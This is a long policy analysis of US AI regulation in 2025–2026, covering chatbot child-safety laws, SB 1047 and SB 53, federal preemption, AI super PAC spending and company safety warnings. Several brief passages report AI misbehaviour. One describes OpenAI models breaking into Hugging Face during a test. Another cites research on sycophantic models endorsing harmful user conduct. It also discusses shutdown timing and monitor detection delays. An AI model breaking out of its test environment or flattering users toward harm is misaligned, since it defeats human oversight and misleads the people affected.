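AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual conversation. Tech groups preferred SB 243, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that two trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each disclosed spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the legislature in the first half of the year,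 though those sums covered many other bills too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said she had never seen an organisation hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* blamed the industry. Newsom's objection was reasonable, even if it came from the industry. Developers know that a language model can produce almost anything if a user is persistent enough, so a court could find nearly every general chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harm. But legislators could have fixed this by requiring reasonable precautions instead, as they did the following year.

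### OpenAI's ballot measure

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's text, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Californians can pass such a measure without the legislature or the governor. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, filed a rival measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have added bans. Under the terms of both, the measure with more votes would prevail, so voters could have approved both and ended up with only the weaker one.

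In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It included age checks, risk assessments, audits and limits on content. These terms went well beyond OpenAI's first proposal, so Common Sense Media had gained something by bargaining. But other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own regulations. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and was hard to enforce. One critic told LAist that if voters approved it, later changes would need two-thirds of the legislature, making it difficult to respond to new dangers. The two sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators took up the measure's framework in a new bill, SB 1119.

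### What changed in SB 1119

Industry and child-safety groups objected to the same phrase in SB 1119 for opposite reasons. The version an Assembly committee considered in July required companies to assess and reasonably reduce several kinds of harm, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called this nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego, had objected to an earlier draft because it seemed to tolerate harm that wasn't severe. It asked whether a toymaker may cause "non-severe burns". The institute also wanted to ban chatbots from simulating friendship or affection with children, which would have changed the product much more than a duty to reduce risks.

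In late August Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the bill, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cites Politico. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Legislators amended the bill on Friday 28 August, and one of the changes narrowed families' right to sue. OpenAI's letter of support is dated the same day. The legislature passed the bill the following Monday, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

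The timing does not show that OpenAI obtained the amendment, since the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had also complained about lawsuits. Two other subjects show how hard it is to attribute a change:

- Advertising. The July version told companies to stop chatbots from "facilitating product advertisements during chats" with children. The version that passed allows labelled, age-appropriate advertisements related to the conversation. ChatGPT carries advertising, but OpenAI had said in January that it would not show any to users it believed were under 18, so other companies may have wanted this change more.
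- Memory. In July the bill would have made chatbots forget children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. In its letter, OpenAI (2026) argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise "concerning patterns", and thanked policymakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory". OpenAI has a point about safety, but memory also lets a chatbot maintain the long, intimate relationship that worries child-safety groups.

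The law requires time limits for minors, safety plans and independent audits, and companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Gizmodo and Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children the same day.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens thirteen days before the bill passed, and said in its letter that the product already did much of what the law would require. The company's safety features made the law easier for OpenAI to accept, though they did not prevent it. This fits Dana and Nadler's experiments, in which voluntary changes by companies could raise support for requiring them of all companies. Smaller competitors may find it harder to comply. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, objected to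 the cost of yearly assessments and audits.

Other large companies left the objections to their trade associations. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the July version unless legislators amended it. Tran and colleagues noticed the same division of labour in comments to federal agencies.

### Definitions that exempt products

In early 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced chatbot bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law, but with extra protections for companies. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and that its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a March hearing. StateScoop reported that a separate Tennessee bill, as amended, covered only chatbots above certain sizes.

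| Wording or rule | Where | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts a chatbot housed within another service | All six except Georgia | Chatbots that Google or Meta build into their other products |
| "Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor | Hawaii | Users whom the company merely suspects are children |
| "An account holder who is a minor" | Arizona | Children who use a chatbot without an account |
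| Only the attorney general can enforce the law | The most restrictive bills | Lawsuits by families |
| At least $25m in yearly revenue and 1 million monthly users | Tennessee | Small companion apps |

The first exemption is the hardest to defend, because a child can have the same conversation with a chatbot inside Instagram as with one that has its own app. The exemption depends on how a company packages its product and has little to do with the danger. Tennessee's threshold has the opposite problem, because it exempts small companies even if they sell romantic chatbots.

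Rules on age involve a trade-off, because a law that covers every user who might be a child pushes companies to check everyone's age. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, thought even Hawaii's wording might do that. Child-safety groups reply that a company can often tell when a user is probably a child, and should not escape its duties just because the child never said so.

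Near-identical bills in six states suggest that someone coordinated them, though legislators also copy one another without any company's help. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. A Chamber of Progress official who had not seen a model bill said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators.

### How many laws there are

Pluribus News' *Lawmakers weigh how best to safeguard kids on chatbots* counted four new state chatbot laws by the spring of 2026, with dozens of bills pending. By August legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. New York's legislature passed one that builds on the text of AB 1064, which Newsom had vetoed.

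Congress has debated a range of approaches but enacted none. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would rely on parents to set time limits and privacy settings. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a broader framework in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill targeting chatbots that hold romantic conversations or encourage self-harm.

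The House passed a package on children's online safety on 29 June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee approved four bills of its own on 5 August, including some on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". Both chambers want a law but disagree about how strong it should be, as they did on social media. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House has tried to get some state AI laws preempted in return for supporting such bills. In October, Huamani and Ortutay wrote that federal legislation still had a long way to go.

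### The case against strict rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose listed supporters have included Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepts that chatbots need some rules for children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) cites suicides and violence as evidence of a "clear need" for effective regulation. But she warns against moral panic and argues that legislators are copying bad ideas from social media policy, such as age checks for everyone, time limits and bans. She argues that these measures would cut children off from useful tools and make adults give up more personal data.

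Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, such as rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. She would have parents mark a device as a child's during setup, so that it signals to each app and website that the user is a minor. California has passed a similar law. From 2027, devices there can send apps a user's age bracket without identifying the user. ITIF's funding is a reason to check its arguments, but Ambrose's proposal would protect privacy better than asking every user for identification.

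Her reliance on parents is less convincing. Meta's own research found no link between parental supervision and teenagers' control over their use of Instagram, and teenagers may hide distress, especially from their parents. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported SB 1119, argues that strict defaults help because parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control".

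Ambrose also tells legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy", chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A Stanford study published in *Science* in 2026 gives some reason to worry about it. AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they trusted such models more. The participants were adults, so the effect on children is unknown. Industry groups are right that "excessively sycophantic", a term in the July version of SB 1119, is hard to define in law.

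The dispute is over what kind of harm chatbots do to children. If the harm is mostly rare, recognisable emergencies, better detection and a call to a parent may be enough, and the claim that the risk is manageable is plausible. If the harm comes from the relationship itself, as children grow dependent on a companion that never disagrees or gets tired, a chatbot that handles every emergency correctly could still be bad for them. The Brookings commentary takes the second view and recommends regulating AI companions like medical products and keeping them from minors. Nobody has yet followed enough children for long enough to show which view is right.

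### Which lessons carry over from social media

Experts told Huamani and Ortutay that the limits in the Meta settlement do not fit AI easily. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said that chatbots' benefits for teenagers are easier to show than those of social media, since many use them for tutoring. A two-hour limit would apply equally to a teenager revising for an exam with ChatGPT and one spending the evening with an AI girlfriend. OpenAI makes the same argument, writing that "AI is not social media" and citing a figure that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. But the same teenager can ask for help with both algebra and loneliness, so the figure is weak evidence of how many confide in ChatGPT.

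California adopted time limits anyway. A law could instead limit only companionship and not homework help, but companies would then have to analyse children's conversations even more closely to sort them by subject.

American legislators may have more freedom to regulate chatbots than they had with social media. Courts protected Instagram's feed partly because it displays what people say, whereas a chatbot's words come from the company's own product. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that a state can restrict chatbots until a higher court rules otherwise. An early decision by one trial judge in Florida gives that view only weak support, and the question is likely to come up again in other lawsuits. In one, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then take his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI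 safety before Congress does* (2026).

The clearest lesson from Instagram is that outsiders need evidence about safety features. Meta could promote "Take a Break" for years because outsiders did not know how few teenagers used it. SB 1119 requires audits, but the July version kept the reports confidential. The attorney general could share them with other agencies, prosecutors and, under confidentiality agreements, researchers, but not with the public. That would help a prosecutor more than a parent choosing a chatbot. The FTC's shop tests of video games were cruder, but the agency published the results, and sales to children fell.

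## Frontier AI: companies that reassure, companies that warn, and what governments did

OpenAI endorsed California's bill on chatbots and children on 28 August 2026. Twelve days later it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules on frontier AI. This reversed its position from 2024, when it opposed a California bill that would have imposed such rules.

### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100m to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does $500m of damage.

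Opponents made different arguments. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that AI posed a catastrophic risk, calling it an illusion. OpenAI came closer to claiming that the risk was manageable. It agreed that powerful models needed oversight, but said the federal government should provide it and that a state law would slow innovation and push engineers out of California. Many start-ups and academics worried that developers of open-weight models could not take responsibility for what strangers did with their copies.

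Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in a public letter in July 2024, and Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed new regulator, removed criminal penalties, and largely limited the attorney general's lawsuits to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had requested the changes before Wiener made them, which is good evidence that it influenced the bill, though other critics wanted some of the same changes.

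Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models in sensitive uses might be just as dangerous. Most of the bill's opponents had complained that it did too much, whereas Newsom seemed to object that it did too little. He had also said publicly that he feared a "chilling effect" on the industry, so the opposition probably influenced him. But that fear doesn't show that he believed the industry had its risks under control.

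### What California and New York passed instead

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on what to do next. Their June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

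| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Training cost over $100m | Yearly revenue over $500m | Training cost over $100m | Yearly revenue over $500m |
| Must hold back an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
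| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |

Both laws mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all its requirements. An earlier draft also required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final votes.

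Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI did not. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. A year later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, but the list does not mention what OpenAI asked of Newsom while SB 53 was still a bill.

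The companies that fought SB 1047 gained a year without a law, followed by a milder one, SB 53. Their opposition wasn't the only reason, because the academics also preferred disclosure. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published plan risks a fine. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its safety practices match the California law and the EU code. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, which suggests that SB 53 has so far done more to make existing promises enforceable than to change what OpenAI does.

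### The rising price of federal preemption

A federal law could still override both state laws, and much of the industry has wanted one. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. Supporters of a federal override have since tried several versions of it.

| Proposal | Limit on state AI laws | Duties for AI companies | Result |
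|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 10 years | None | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | 5 years, with exceptions such as child safety | None | Collapsed within days |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and threats to their broadband money | None | Cannot repeal a state law |
| House draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Audits twice a year | Democratic opposition within hours |
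| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state laws | Duty of care; the government could block unsafe models | Talks stalled |

The Senate was less united than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Days earlier, Republican leaders had expected to keep some version of the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated the five-year compromise, then abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians exposed. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, almost no senator had a reason to vote for it.

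Supporters of blocking state AI rules have had to offer more each time. In 2025 they offered states and safety groups nothing in exchange for ten years without state rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the House draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits every six months, and that Democrats still rejected it hours after its release. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is herself a Democrat. By September, the Senate draft that Stan describes included a power to keep a model off the market, which is stricter than anything in SB 53.

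Trump's order did not stop the states either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The AI Policy Institute's poll found that few voters want to bar states from regulating AI, so legislators risked little by ignoring the order.

### What the industry's money bought

The political fund Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook. It works through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25m each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

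The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against him, and Public First spent about $15m for him. He lost in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had reason to say so after losing, but his defeat did not repeal the RAISE Act, which was already law.

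After the primary, both networks pulled back. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its money for November into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8m for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate contest. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

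AI super PACs spent $79m on 68 House and Senate seats. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170m of the $250m total, so that result reflects cryptocurrency more than AI. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost, but that may be because it was a good year for Democrats, not because voters were angry about AI. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, however, which is harder to explain by party.

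The money's main effect may not show up in election results. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White writes that cryptocurrency groups get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them. An AI fund could likewise discourage a member from sponsoring a bill without spending anything in that member's district. If AI funds do have this effect, the 2026 results weakened it. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

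### The warnings of September 2026

While donors funded a campaign for light regulation, the heads of the leading companies became more alarmed in public. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers that listed AI companies among them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. At the time he thought slowing down was hopeless because authoritarian countries would carry on. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves as slowly as Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

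The break-in at Hugging Face in July made the warnings more concrete. On 18 August OpenAI paused its training of frontier models and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company wrote of "growing risks" and said early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability rated "Critical" under its safety policy.

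Lehane appealed to Congress on 9 September. He wrote that AI systems that speed up AI research require "more than voluntary commitments", and asked for common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. The rules would cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, not start-ups. He added that the recent jump in its models' abilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had not endorsed before.

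On Saturday 12 September Amodei went further, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him, although the three men's companies, including Musk's xAI, were spending enormous sums to overtake one another.

Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), and on Monday he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and the chair of his council of science advisers, called the idea that AI will wipe out humanity a "hoax". *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, by Lexie White, also quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop".

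Sacks gave the same advice in a less hostile form. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. A company that warns of danger therefore invites the reply that it should stop on its own.

OpenAI answers that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, which is the dilemma in Han and colleagues' model. Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a weaker one for the largest disasters, because a company worth $500bn cannot lose more than $500bn, even if the damage is ten times as much.

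### A voluntary accord instead of a law

The Senate was already working on a bill before Amodei's essay. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, Gold described renewed disagreement over how far it should go. The essay had at least one visible effect. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, spoke to Senator Amy Klobuchar that Saturday night about a "path forward".

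The companies agreed on the danger but disagreed about the bill. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with the companies. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee that would handle a bill, thought it naive to expect China to copy American restraint.

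On 16 September, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand standards that the government, not the companies, would set and enforce. Bores signed as an individual. The signatories also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules. They argued that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies choose to reveal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a pause on the most advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Casar argued that the companies themselves were "ringing the alarm bells".

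By 29 September the talks had stalled. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said that senators did not yet agree on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day the heads of the largest AI companies went to the White House and signed the "morally binding" accord.

The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its only reference to legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Brockman signed for OpenAI, 20 days after Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. Amodei also signed, while telling reporters that the risks were "very real" and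 that how to address them was still under discussion.

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own framework, which gives the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework is a set of principles that a later bill could use.

### OpenAI's claim of control in November

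OpenAI returned to reassurance on 18 November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. The statement also carries a warning, because it treats the models as dangerous enough to need isolation, constant monitoring and a plan for incidents. It presents those measures as the way to keep the danger under control.

Some of OpenAI's claims are unusually specific. The company says it trains models in an environment without internet access, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An auditor could check the 35-second figure by timing a shutdown, but most of the 2023 White House commitments can't be tested that directly.

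The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. A model that takes ten actions a second could take 350 more after the order, but it would already have taken 36,000 if the monitors needed an hour to spot the problem. Detection time matters far more, and it is harder to measure because testers have to invent the kinds of misbehaviour that monitors might miss.

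The company has also put caution ahead of a product launch. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, in the words of its safety chief, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before the White House meeting. That timing suited the company, but The Wall Street Journal had already reported the delay, and a company is unlikely to give up a launch for one good headline.

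Around the end of November, OpenAI asked other laboratories to adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit lies and how a laboratory would pass the check. Brockman, who signed the proposal, has therefore asked for limits on AI and helped pay for a campaign against strict regulation of it in the same year, so OpenAI's position depends on which of its activities one looks at.

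### Does warning pay better than reassurance?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an essay for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that warnings are themselves a way to avoid regulation. Cigarette companies asked for more research, while AI executives, he writes, talk about the end of civilisation. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies that build AI can control it. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

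Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the voluntary rules companies had accepted in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

The Act fits his theory badly. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special duties for general-purpose models, but the version adopted in 2024 requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The talk of catastrophe therefore coincided with more regulation of the companies that had warned of it. The Commission formally proposed to loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and companies had lobbied for that mainly by complaining about cost and competitiveness.

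Experiments also count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group. A few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, however, and distraction could still happen in politics because legislatures have limited time, even if readers can worry about both kinds of risk.

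California offers some evidence against the idea that focusing on extinction distracts from present harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes.

The events of 2026 support a narrower version of the theory. The extinction statement came out in May 2023, and companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that July. Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, and companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Both times, companies warned of disaster and soon afterwards promised to regulate themselves. But Trump had opposed stricter rules before the warnings and would probably have preferred self-regulation whatever the companies said.

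The warnings also had drawbacks for the companies. They gave Casar and Sanders an argument for a ban, angered a president whose government buys AI, and brought ridicule from conservatives. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei perhaps "the most annoying CEO in the country". Leading the Future's donors, who most want light rules, paid for the opposite message, which they presumably would not have done if warning were the best way to avoid regulation. A warning may still help a company recruit researchers or impress customers with the power of its product, but none of this evidence tests that.

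### An independent case that AI can be managed

Some researchers who do not speak for the industry also think society can manage AI's risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

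They put their hope in institutions and in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A request for a marketing email can look the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a fraudster, so safeguards inside the model will often fail. An email provider can check who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead. On this view, much of the protection belongs in email systems, banks and hospitals, where it works no matter whose model the attacker used.

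This is a better argument for manageability than the one companies usually make, because it does not depend on trusting them. It also leads to different requests, since Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence. That means public money and more capable agencies, which an executive leaves out when citing them in favour of light rules.

Resilience depends on defenders keeping pace with attackers. Suppose attackers once needed 90 days to exploit a newly found software flaw and a hospital needed 60 to repair it, which left a margin of 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the hospital's to 20, the hospital is exposed for 15 days even though it repairs flaws three times as fast. Gates lost his optimism partly because he thinks attackers are outpacing defenders. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that this is a reason to spend more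 on hospitals' defences, as they propose.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their view. They expect slow adoption to give society time, but OpenAI's models broke in during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a lesson closer to theirs, hoping that the laboratories would now give defenders more resources. The two sides differ mainly over whether a future failure of this kind would stay small enough to repair. Studying past technologies can't settle that, and one contained break-in is weak evidence either way.

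### Incidents, elections or messages?

Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." California and New York passed their laws without such a moment in 2025, before any AI model had broken into another company. Congress had one in the summer of 2026 but passed nothing before the election.

The break-in changed what politicians and companies were willing to discuss. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. The House draft written before the break-in relied on audits, while the Senate draft written after it would let the government block a model. Different people wrote the two drafts, so the break-in may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI also supported bills it had not backed before, citing its models' new abilities.

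The election explains some of the timing in Washington. It delayed the Senate committee's vote and gave Trump a reason to gather the executives five weeks before polling day, at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Legislative calendars explain the timing of state laws better than either incidents or elections do. California's governor has only weeks to sign or veto the many bills passed at the end of each session, so the state's AI laws tend to arrive in September or October, regardless of what happened that summer.

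Companies' messages came too late to have affected when the laws passed. Three of the four California bills that Lehane endorsed on 9 September had cleared the legislature before OpenAI announced its support. Companies had more influence on the wording of bills, as Anthropic did with SB 1047, and in places where passing a law was hardest. One party controls the governorship and both houses in California and New York, while most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes, so an objection that only removes one clause from a state bill can be enough to stop a federal bill.
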